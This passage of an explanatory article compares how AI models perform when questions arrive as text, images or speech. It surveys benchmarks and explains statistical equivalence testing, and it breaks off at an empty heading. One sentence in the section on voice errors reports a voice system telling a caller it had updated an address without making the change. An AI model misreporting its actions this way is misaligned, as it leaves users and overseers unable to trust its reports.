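The 19.6-point average comes from a filtered set of questions. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini-2.0-Flash, their proxy for models in general, answered it correctly as text, got it wrong when they deleted the words that pictures would replace, and got it right when captions of the pictures replaced those words.

The first two conditions probably make the gap larger than it would be on MMLU as a whole. They remove questions that are too hard even as text, where pictures can hardly lower the score further, and questions that a model can answer without the replaced words. If pictures lowered a model's score by 20 points on questions where those words matter and had no effect on the rest, and the two kinds were equally common, the overall drop would be only 10 points. The third condition has the opposite effect, because it removes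 pictures that the proxy couldn't describe well enough.

Luck in the selection is less of a concern, because Hua and colleagues left the proxy out of the comparison. A model whose correct answers determined which questions were kept would tend to do worse on a second attempt, even with the same text. Also, the nine other models they tested with blank images scored almost the same with them as with text alone.

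They also rebuilt the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the proxy. The nine models they retested stayed in the same order, but the gap grew for eight of them, including Gemini-3-Flash, where it rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points. The ranking therefore seems reliable, but the size of the gap can change by several points depending on the proxy. Both versions used the same kind of filter, so neither measures the loss on ordinary questions.

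### Failure to recognize and failure to reason

Why models do worse with images depends on the kind of image. When a whole question is shown as a picture of text, the larger models can usually read it, but several still do badly because they skip the reasoning or don't treat the words as instructions. When pictures of things replace words, most of the drop in performance comes from trouble recognizing what the pictures mean.

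Prompting and training also affect printed text and pictures of things differently. Asking for step-by-step reasoning restored much of the accuracy on printed GSM8K problems. Similar prompts didn't reliably reduce the gap for pictures of things in the three models on which Hua and colleagues tried them. The gap widened by about 3 points in Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed by about as much in the 8B version.

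Hua and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL-7B on each kind of image separately. Training on pictures of printed words raised its accuracy at reading words from 90.0 to 92.7 percent, but its score on questions with pictures of things fell from 44.7 to 43.9 percent. Training on pictures of things raised that score to 51.3 percent and also improved reading slightly. The two skills overlap, but a model can get better at reading words in images without getting better at questions with pictures of things.

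Reasoning can still help with recognition. A model that writes at length can state what an image shows and check whether that fits the rest of the question. This may be why reasoning models lose less accuracy when images replace text.

Finding what inside a model makes its answers differ between modalities is harder. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) reports internal signals that predicted whether a model would answer an image and a recording differently, but changing those signals hardly affected the model's answers.

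### Chess, molecules, music and graphs

Specialists in some fields use both written notation and diagrams, so a test can compare how models handle the two. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 3,200 multiple-choice questions from four such fields. Chess positions were shown as a line of letters and digits or as a board, and molecules as a string of symbols or as a structural diagram. Music was shown in a text notation or as sheet music, and graphs, which are networks of connected points, as a table of ones and zeros or as a drawing.

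The table gives accuracy in percent, first with text and then with the image. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Chess | Chemistry | Music | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 / 74.6 | 91.0 / 75.8 | 80.6 / 34.3 | 79.1 / 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.6 / 71.8 | 94.5 / 85.1 | 58.1 / 34.8 | 97.4 / 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2 / 58.6 | 57.5 / 55.9 | 42.5 / 34.1 | 64.7 / 41.4 |

The gap between text and images varies widely between fields, which an average would mostly hide. GPT-5 did slightly better with an image of a chessboard than with chess notation, but scored 46 points lower on sheet music than on music written in text notation. Tang and colleagues found that models often reported nonexistent connections in graph drawings where two lines crossed near the edge of an image patch. Changing the resolution, removing the colours or turning the images upside down changed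 scores by at most about 3 points, so image quality alone did not explain the problem.

Text input has problems too, because the software that splits it into tokens can cut a molecule's formula into meaningless pieces or join two neighbouring pawns, written "PP", into one token. However, forcing Qwen2.5-VL-72B to read each chess symbol separately barely changed its score, which went from 54.2 percent to 54.0. The model had learned chess notation with the usual tokens, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

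Tang and colleagues also measured how often a model chose the same answer in both forms. If its accuracy is *p* with text and *q* with images, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expected agreement is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / 3

GPT-5 scored 80.4 percent overall with text and 63.2 percent with images. By chance, its answers to the two forms would agree about 53 percent of the time, and they actually agreed 62.7 percent of the time. Using the same weights for both forms therefore made its answers only moderately more consistent than chance. The two forms could also complement each other, since GPT-5 answered 99.9 percent of the questions about a graph correctly when it received both the table and the drawing.

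A model's gap on one kind of image is a poor predictor of its gap on another. Among eight models tested on both SEAM and TokenSwap, the gaps on the two tests were not clearly correlated, although accuracy was strongly correlated. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest correlation between the gaps.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to the ARC-Easy science questions, is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Developers usually give language models the grids as lists of digits, with one digit for each colour.

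Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested the two steps separately. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Rule found and applied in text | Rule found from pictures, applied in text | Rule found and applied with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures helped the models find the rule but made them much worse at applying it, so the better format can change partway through a problem. A picture makes a rotation or a symmetry easy to see, while in a list of digits two cells that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart. But to apply a rule, the model has to get every cell right, and models often confuse neighbouring cells in a large picture.

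In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that low scores on such puzzles mostly reflect poor perception. When they had GPT-4o describe each picture separately before trying to solve the puzzle, its success rate on a simplified version of ARC rose from 8.05 to 20.13 percent. They also examined failed attempts across three sets of puzzles and traced about 80 percent of the errors to perception.

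That figure probably understates the reasoning problem, because the researchers attributed each failure to the first step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid might also have failed to find the rule. In a sample of 50 of the simplified puzzles, descriptions reduced the failures due to perception from 39 to 24, but the failures due to reasoning rose from 5 to 13. Writing the descriptions may also have helped the way a chain of thought does.

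These are older models, but Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) tested a more specialized one in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* They trained a standard vision network from scratch only on ARC puzzles in picture form, then trained it briefly on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered. It solved 60.4 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, which was competitive with the leading language models of the time. This shows that a network can learn to apply these rules precisely to pictures, so the losses that Zhang and colleagues measured probably come from how general-purpose models process images and what they learn in training.

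## Does a model reason as well from speech as from text?

The best closed models perform almost as well when a user speaks a question as when the user types it. In 2026 tests that gave each model questions in both speech and text, Google's Gemini models scored less than 3 points lower on speech on average, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored about 5 points lower. A group of open-weight models scored about 8 points lower. Some studies report gaps of 40 to 70 points because they compare a voice model with a stronger text model that had more time to reason.

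### Two ways to build a voice system

The older design, called a cascade, chains three programs. A speech recognizer transcribes the user's words, a language model answers the transcript in text, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud. A developer can use the strongest text model available and read the transcripts to find faults. But the language model never receives the user's tone of voice. If the recognizer writes "fifteen" for "fifty", the model may also reason correctly from the wrong number. Each program adds delay.

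A direct speech model takes in the sound itself, using an audio encoder to turn the recording into tokens that enter the language model much as visual tokens do. These tokens can preserve tone, but the model has to recognize the words as well as answer the question. Developers also usually start from a language model trained on text. Models that also generate speech directly can lose fluency. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) found that models generating only speech produced much weaker language than text models, and that generating text alongside the speech closed much of the gap.

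With either design, a voice system in a live conversation has to start talking within a second or two, which leaves little time for a chain of thought, and it can't take back what it has said.

### VERA and its text baseline

In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced VERA, a benchmark of 2,931 questions adapted from existing text tests. They rewrote the questions so a person could say them aloud, turned them into synthetic speech, and tested 12 voice systems. The table gives accuracy in percent. The average also covers questions about long documents and questions that require web research.

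| System | Form | Mathematics | Science | Facts | Average of five parts | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | Text | 63.5 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-realtime | Voice | 6.1 | 13.0 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| LiveAnswer (cascade with GPT-5) | Voice | 59.1 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |

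Lin and colleagues emphasize the gap in mathematics between GPT-5, which solved 74.8 percent of the problems from text, and GPT-realtime, which solved 6.1 percent from speech. But these are different models, and most of the 68.7-point gap would probably have appeared even if both had received typed questions. GPT-4o, an older text model that doesn't reason at length, solved only 12 of the 115 problems in typed form, compared with GPT-realtime's 7 in spoken form. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose strong text models, because a voice model given text is still built for speed, and they acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of speech.

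The cascade is a better comparison because it uses GPT-5 for the reasoning. It still scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 in mathematics, which Lin and colleagues attribute largely to the last step, where a smaller model turned GPT-5's reasoning into a spoken answer. On the long-document questions, which require exact wording, the cascade scored 0.2 percent. A voice system can therefore introduce errors when it turns a correct answer into speech, as well as when it processes the spoken question.

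*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* says in its later conference abstract that "every reasonable mitigation fails", including more time to think. The evidence on thinking time comes from one open model, Audio Flamingo 3. Turning on its thinking mode raised the delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and lowered the average score from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. But the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so it may have been too weak to benefit.

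### Voice models in 2026

Scores have risen quickly since then. Big Bench Audio has 1,000 spoken questions about logic, directions, counting and who is telling the truth. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 92 percent with typed questions and answers. Voice versions of GPT-4o scored 74 percent with typed questions and spoken answers, and 66 percent when both were spoken. A cascade built on GPT-4o scored almost as high as the text-only version.

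In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed nine voice models above 98 percent, led by Ming-3.0-audio-flash at 99.8. The leaderboard has no scores for typed questions, but none of the nine models could gain as much as 2 points if the questions were typed. The test is now too easy to reveal much about the best models.

Current models can also answer harder spoken questions. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight models on 353 spoken tasks from four text benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 84.2 percent and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 31.3 percent. The study compares tones of voice, not speech with text, so these scores don't show how much accuracy the models lose when questions are spoken instead of written.

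Long conversations are more difficult. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, had voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI complete 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, by talking to a simulated caller:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, text | 54% |
| Voice systems, clear audio | 31–51% |
| Voice systems, noise, accents and interruptions | 26–38% |

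The size of the gap again depends on which text model is used for comparison. With clear audio, the best voice system was 34 points behind GPT-5 but only 3 behind GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length.

*tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*, a study led by the company Sierra, reports that the best voice score rose from 30 percent for an August 2025 model to 67 percent for one from April 2026. The best text models scored about 85 percent. On a newer version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8 percent and Gemini 4 Live at 75.0 percent. Some of these systems pair a voice model with a separate model. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, for example, uses the separate model for reasoning and tool calls.

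### The same model given speech and text

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, gave each model 313 requests that required a tool call, both typed and spoken. They also gave each model an automatic transcript of the speech, as in a cascade. Scores are in percent:

| Model | Typed request | Speech | Transcript of the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
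| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower on speech than on text, and neither design was consistently better. Ambiguous wording had a much larger effect, lowering Qwen3-Omni's score by 24.6 points when Laskar and colleagues rewrote the typed requests. Real callers may well be less precise than people who type, so a test that uses written requests read aloud could understate how hard voice work is.

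*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 428 user interruptions in simulated service calls. It measured how often a model's next reply moved the task forward better than a reply from GPT-4o Audio. Six Gemini set-ups did almost equally well with recordings and transcripts, differing by 0.7 points on average. Nine open-weight set-ups did 7.9 points worse with recordings. The test judged replies as text, so it doesn't measure any loss from speaking the answer.

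### Misheard words and lost reasoning

Speech recognition errors explain part of the loss. Laskar and colleagues examined requests that a model handled correctly when typed but not when spoken. In 57 percent of Gemini's failures and 54 percent of GPT-Realtime-1.5's, the model chose the right tool but entered a wrong or incomplete value, such as a misheard name. In another 26 and 37 percent, respectively, the model made the wrong decision about whether to use a tool, an error that better speech recognition might not fix.

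These failures overstate the effect of speech somewhat. Gemini had 229 in 1,878 spoken requests, or 12 percent, yet its average score fell by only 2.6 points. Other requests must have gone better in speech than in text, or some of the failures must have been partial. The models also sampled their answers where possible, so a second typed run would probably have produced some failures too.

Accents can matter more than background noise. In Ray and colleagues' retail tasks, synthetic voices with varied accents lowered xAI's score from 48 to 30 percent but Google's by only a point. Noise lowered the three systems' scores by 4 points on average. Systems often failed to take down names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, so they couldn't confirm the caller's identity. But the voice systems made more logical errors than transcription errors, 13 to 10, on tasks that text models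 could do and most voice systems couldn't, even with clear audio. One system told a caller it had updated an address without making the change.

A transcript helps separate the two causes. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni scored 12.8 points lower on a set of reasoning tasks when given speech instead of the original text. Giving it a transcript of the speech recovered 7.5 of those points. The remaining 5.3 may reflect transcription errors, although changing the input also changes how the language model processes it. On a general knowledge test, the transcript lowered the score.

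Most of the gap on these reasoning tasks came from one puzzle, Web of Lies, in which several people say whether others lie or tell the truth. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same in a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4. Both did no better than guessing on the spoken puzzles but scored 86.8 and 91.6 percent on the typed ones. Without this puzzle, Qwen scored 1.9 points higher with speech than with text, and Phi-4's drop from text to speech shrank from 13.1 to 3.9 points. Asking the models to first list the people raised their scores on the spoken puzzles by 16.4 and 24.4 points, so they had probably recognized many of the names but lost track of who said what.

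This weakness is less severe in the best current models. Web of Lies makes up a quarter of Big Bench Audio, so a model that guessed on those questions and answered all the others correctly would score only about 87.5 percent overall.

Some direct models may work much like a cascade inside. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared Ultravox, a direct model built on Llama-3.1-8B, with a cascade that fed transcripts to the same Llama model. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong one 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In 81 percent of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model. Another direct model, Qwen2-Audio, gave the same answers as its matching cascade less often, so the result doesn't hold for every design.

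### Time to think

Many voice models now let developers choose how much the model reasons before it speaks. These are Artificial Analysis's scores on Big Bench Audio:

| Model | Minimal reasoning | High reasoning | Seconds to first sound, minimal / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8% | 96.6% | 1.12 / 1.14 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8% | 95.8% | 0.97 / 1.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3% | 96.6% | 0.96 / 2.99 |

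The questions were spoken in both cases, so the 25-point gains for two of the models came from reasoning rather than from better speech recognition. This is strong evidence against VERA's conclusion that more thinking time doesn't help. Reported delays differ. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, about twice the leaderboard's figure. Some newer models start quickly and still score well. Gemini 4 Live, at its high setting, starts in 0.39 seconds and scores 98.3 percent.

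Running a model live can also make it less accurate about the sound itself. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared live models with models from the same families that received a complete recording. The live models scored about 10 points lower on questions about the audio, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of seven pairs. The paired models may have different weights.

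### The cost of training on speech

If training on speech damages a model's reasoning, its scores on spoken and typed questions both fall, and the gap between them may stay small, so comparing the two scores can miss the damage. To detect it, researchers have to compare the speech model with the text model it came from. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) made this comparison and found that Qwen3-Omni's thinking version was substantially worse at typed reasoning than its text-only predecessor. The paper's own model, Audex, roughly matched its predecessor, so the damage is avoidable.

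Training aimed at spoken reasoning can also improve typed reasoning. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), such training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's typed score from 76.2 to 78.6 percent. What a model learns only through text does not always carry over to speech. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) describes models that learned a new fact from text and could give it in reply to a typed question, but not to the same question spoken aloud.

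### Tone of voice

A transcript leaves out most of the emotion, emphasis and accent in speech, so a direct model should do better than a cascade when the answer depends on them. In Billa's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash detected sarcasm in television clips 68.1 percent of the time, against 60.0 percent for a cascade with a different language model. The two tied at about 52 percent on recognizing emotions, and the open-weight direct models mostly did worse than the cascade on both tests.

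*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* reports a much larger advantage for sound. On 2,420 questions, some of which depended on how the speaker sounded, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Part of the gap came from differences in how the models formatted their answers.

Models may still miss subtle cues in a speaker's tone. Luo and colleagues recorded each task in a neutral and a mildly frustrated synthetic voice. Human listeners correctly identified which voice they heard 65.3 percent of the time. When the wording was neutral, none of the eight models labelled more than 3.1 percent of the frustrated recordings as frustrated, although seven usually recognized strong acted anger. In the two open-weight models, a simple classifier could partly detect the frustration in the audio encoder, but the signal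 weakened before the model answered. The frustrated voice had no clear effect on accuracy in seven of the models. The eighth, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 7.7 points higher with it, though it almost never reported frustration.

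## How can one test whether a result carries over?

In a fair test, the tester changes only the hardware, the architecture or the input modality, gives both versions the same questions, and compares the results question by question against a margin chosen beforehand. Similar average scores don't show that a capability transfers, and neither does a difference that isn't statistically significant.

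### The claim and the margin

The tester starts by writing down the claim, for example that a model answers graduate-level science questions as accurately on a company's new servers as on its old ones, to within 2 percentage points. The margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, so it depends on what people use the model for. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that no universal rule can set the margin, although some fields have a standard. For example, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25.

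A tester who picks the equivalence margin after seeing the results can always find one wide enough to support a claim of equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each of its results would support, but presents these figures only as limits on how large the effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence.

### Same questions, repeated runs

Everything except the part under test should stay the same, including the prompt wording, sampling settings, answer length limit and marking software, and this needs checking. When Singh compared public results for compressed models and their originals, he counted a question only if the full prompt was identical for both models. Some pairs on a public leaderboard had no questions in common, which a reader could not have told from the scores.

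Repeating the runs reduces only some of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise caused by a model giving different answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. More runs average out the first kind, but reducing the second requires more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the score by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

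Giving both systems the same questions makes smaller gaps detectable, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if the tester compares only their overall scores. Comparing results question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also sampling many answers per question lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

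Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs because it changes the model's behavior as well as reducing the variation in its answers. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60 percent of the time will always get it right at temperature zero, and one that gets it right 40 percent of the time never will. The results may also depend more heavily on which questions the test contains. Miller therefore recommends leaving the temperature alone unless the claim is about the lower setting.

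Related questions also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each asked in several languages. Miller found that the standard error on this test was almost twice as large once he took the grouping into account. The same applies to ten questions about one document or ten pictures of one problem.

If the change of substrate involves chance, the tester should repeat the change too. Compression methods, for example, often use a random sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh compared two such methods in eight cases, and in five of them a different sample changed which method performed better.

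### Comparing the answers one by one

Suppose a company gives its old and new servers the same 198 questions, with these results:

| | New servers right | New servers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old servers right | 138 | 12 |
| Old servers wrong | 6 | 42 |

The new servers lose 12 correct answers and gain 6, so accuracy falls 3.0 points, from 75.8 to 72.7 percent. McNemar's test uses only these 18 questions, because the other 180, on which the old and new servers both succeeded or both failed, don't show which is better. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur with a probability of about 0.24. That is well above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

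This exact form of the test is rather conservative with small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The mid-*p* value here is about 0.17, so the difference still isn't significant.

A confidence interval shows how large the change might be. If *b* is the number of answers lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the change is

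*s* = √[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / √*n*

which comes to 2.13 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about −7.2 to +1.1 points. A tester who had only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent, and the interval would run from −11.6 to +5.6.

To make this comparison, the tester needs to keep the result for each question and match it across the two conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but did not link them, so its equivalence test used only three run averages per condition.

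Some of a model's answers normally differ between runs, even when nothing has changed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same set-up, and 1.3 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong. Switching to another inference engine, a different number of GPUs or an older type of GPU changed 2.4 to 2.8 percent. None of these switches significantly lowered accuracy.

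Larger disagreement doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy either. One 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7 percent of the results with no drop in accuracy. Using 8 bits only for attention and its stored record of earlier tokens changed 9.0 percent, but accuracy fell by a highly significant 0.8 points.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equivalence

In the example, a *p* of 0.24 means that the result would not be surprising if the two sets of servers were equally accurate. It would also not be surprising if the new servers were 3 or even 6 points worse. A test with very few questions will almost never find a significant difference, so a company could use one to appear to prove that any two systems were the same.

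An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin and requires evidence against that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, two one-sided tests, or TOST. If *d* is the observed change and *m* the margin, the tester can claim equivalence only if

(*d* + *m*)/*s* > 1.645 and (*d* − *m*)/*s* < −1.645

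The left-hand condition rules out a loss of *m* or more, and the right-hand condition rules out a gain of *m* or more. Each has a 5 percent risk of error, so a result passes both exactly when the whole 90 percent confidence interval is inside the margin. A buyer worried only about losses can use the left-hand condition alone.

The next table shows the example again, together with a test that has ten times as many questions and the same proportions of lost and gained answers:

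| Questions | Lost / gained | Change | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 12 / 6 | −3.0 | −7.2 to +1.1 | −6.5 to +0.5 |
| 1,980 | 120 / 60 | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.7 | −4.1 to −1.9 |

With 198 questions, the result is inconclusive. A gain of 2 points or a loss of 7 is unlikely, but the tester cannot tell whether the servers differ or whether any difference is smaller than 2 points.

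With 1,980 questions, the new servers are clearly less accurate, because the 95 percent interval excludes zero. The company can't claim equivalence within 2 points, since the loss could be as large as 4. It also can't quite show that the loss is more than 2 points, because the 90 percent interval just includes −1.9, a loss of less than 2 points. Showing this would take about 2,300 questions with the same proportions.

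If the company had chosen a margin of 5 points beforehand, the larger test would have shown equivalence despite the significant loss. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, has real cases of this. On 900 matched puzzles, four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by no more than 4.8 points, well within the margin of 10. For many uses, though, a 10-point margin would be too wide.

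The number of questions needed depends on the margin and on *p*, the share of questions on which only one system is right. For an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when there is truly no difference, it is approximately

*n* = 8.56 × *p* / *m*²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of questions. In the example, *p* is 18/198, or 9.1 percent, so a 2-point margin needs about 1,950 questions.

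Singh gives lower figures for compressed models, typically 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. His formula gives each one-sided test an 80 percent chance of passing, but the chance that both pass, as they must, is only 60 percent. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA. MMLU is the easier test but needs more questions because compression changes more of its answers. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so at the same rate of disagreement, a single run could reliably show equivalence within about 4.6 points, but not within 2.

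Inconclusive results are very common. Among the newer compressed models in Singh's collection, 17 percent of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, 6 percent showed a significant difference, and the other 78 percent showed neither.

### Controls for hardware and software

To test a change of chip or serving software, the tester needs a reference deployment known to work, with the official weights and the developer's recommended settings. Artificial Analysis publishes the details of its references, including the type and number of GPUs, the engine version, the number formats and the exact release of the weights, so others can rebuild them. Its label "within range" means only that it found no significant difference, which does not establish that the two deployments are equivalent. Its confidence intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs, so they can show whether a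 host matches the reference on the questions tested, but they understate the uncertainty about other questions.

Running the same model on a second engine can help locate a fault. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7 percent on vLLM, compared with 57.2 percent for the original. When they spot-checked the same weights on a different engine, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in vLLM rather than damage from compression. To separate the effects of the chip from those of the software, a tester can run each engine on each chip, as Pape and colleagues did.

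### Controls for architecture

A comparison of architectures should match the training data, the amount of computation, the number of weights and the stage of training. Differences in data alone can affect scores more than the architecture does. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), NVIDIA trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens from different web collections, and their average scores differed by up to 7 points. The stage of training also matters, since whether Olmo 3 or Olmo Hybrid was better at coding changed from one stage to another. Merrill and colleagues note that a slightly different method of training on long inputs may have affected the later results in that comparison.

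Researchers also have to tune every model, not just the new one. If they try 20 learning rates for their own design but copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, the baseline may score worse only because of those settings. *Physics of Language Models* reports that differences between architectures can almost disappear in small, carefully tuned models. But larger experiments aren't automatically more reliable, because a large baseline can also be badly tuned and a single run may happen to produce an unusually good model.

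Training each design at several sizes shows whether the gap between designs grows or shrinks with scale. *ArchSpace* (2026) combines such scaling curves with tests of many learning rates and batch sizes to estimate how well each design would do at its best settings. But curves with few points can mislead. Suppose two designs would both score 50 percent at a small size and 60 at a large one, but poor tuning lowers the first design's score at the small size to 45. That design then appears to improve by 15 points instead of 10, and a straight line through its scores wrongly predicts that it will pull ahead at larger sizes. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) warns of this problem in comparisons of published models.

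### Controls for the form of the input

When a question is converted from text to an image or a recording, the tester has to show that its content can still be recovered. People can try to identify what each image shows, and a model can answer from captions, as in the tests by Hua and colleagues. Testers can also vary how much of the content they convert. In Hua and colleagues' test, the average score fell by 13.5 points with one picture per question and by around 20 with more, as one would expect if the pictures caused the drop.

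In a read-then-solve condition, the model transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its transcript, which separates reading from reasoning. If it does as well as with the original text, it could read the image, and its lower score on images came from what it did afterward. Fully separating the two steps requires putting the transcript in a new request, but this doesn't always give a higher score than doing both in one answer. On GSM8K, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 56.9 percent in one answer and 94.8 percent in two requests, while GPT-5.2 scored 77.9 percent in one answer and 68.2 percent in two requests.

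If the score stays low, the tester should look at the transcripts, because an average error rate can hide the mistakes that matter. One misread operator can ruin a mathematics problem, while several misspelled names may do no harm. Across the models and tests that Sun and colleagues examined, the share of words a model got wrong was only weakly related to its accuracy (a correlation of 0.16). The same method works for speech, with a transcript of the recording.

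### Floor and ceiling effects

A test that is far too easy or too hard can hide a real loss. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the relationship between ability and score as an S-curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On a typical S-curve, a loss of ability that lowers one model's score from 50 to 38 percent would lower another's from 98 to only 97 percent.

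These effects can also create an apparent difference between two systems. When Hua and colleagues replaced words with pictures in their test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4, but Claude's errors became 4.6 times as common and Qwen's 1.6 times. Unclear pictures may explain some of Claude's new errors, but which model seems more robust still depends on whether one measures points lost or the growth in errors. Hua and colleagues also divide each loss by the model's score on text, which allows for weak models' lower starting points but doesn't remove the ceiling.

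A model that scores 30 percent on a four-option test can lose only about 5 points before it does no better than guessing. A low score may also come from the prompt rather than the model. Pixtral-12B scored under 10 percent on both typed GSM8K problems and images of them, but it scored 75.9 percent on the images when Sun and colleagues told it to transcribe the image before solving the problem. The two low scores therefore don't show that it handles both forms equally badly.

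The best remedy is to use questions of mixed difficulty and leave out systems that are close to guessing, as *NOLLI* does. Kübler and colleagues suggest also removing questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. In ten runs of Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, the result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Removing these questions saves time, but it makes any difference in scores larger in percentage points, so a margin chosen for the full test no longer applies.

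### Prompts and tools tuned for one system

Developers usually adjust a prompt until their own system does well, which puts any other system at a disadvantage. Suppose system A scores 80 percent with its own prompt and 70 with B's, while B scores 79 with its own and 72 with A's. A leads by 8 points if the tester uses A's prompt and trails by 9 with B's, although the two are only 1 point apart when each uses its own prompt. A tester can detect this effect by running both systems with both prompts.

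Tools can have an even larger effect. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent by giving it instructions and tools such as a file editor. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, changed scores by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface testers use to reach the model also matters. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and a standard one.

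Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the best available product to find the limit of what a model can do. A standard scaffold may still suit one model better than another. If testers instead tune the set-up for each system, they should put the same effort into each and use different questions for tuning than for the final test.

### What a report should state

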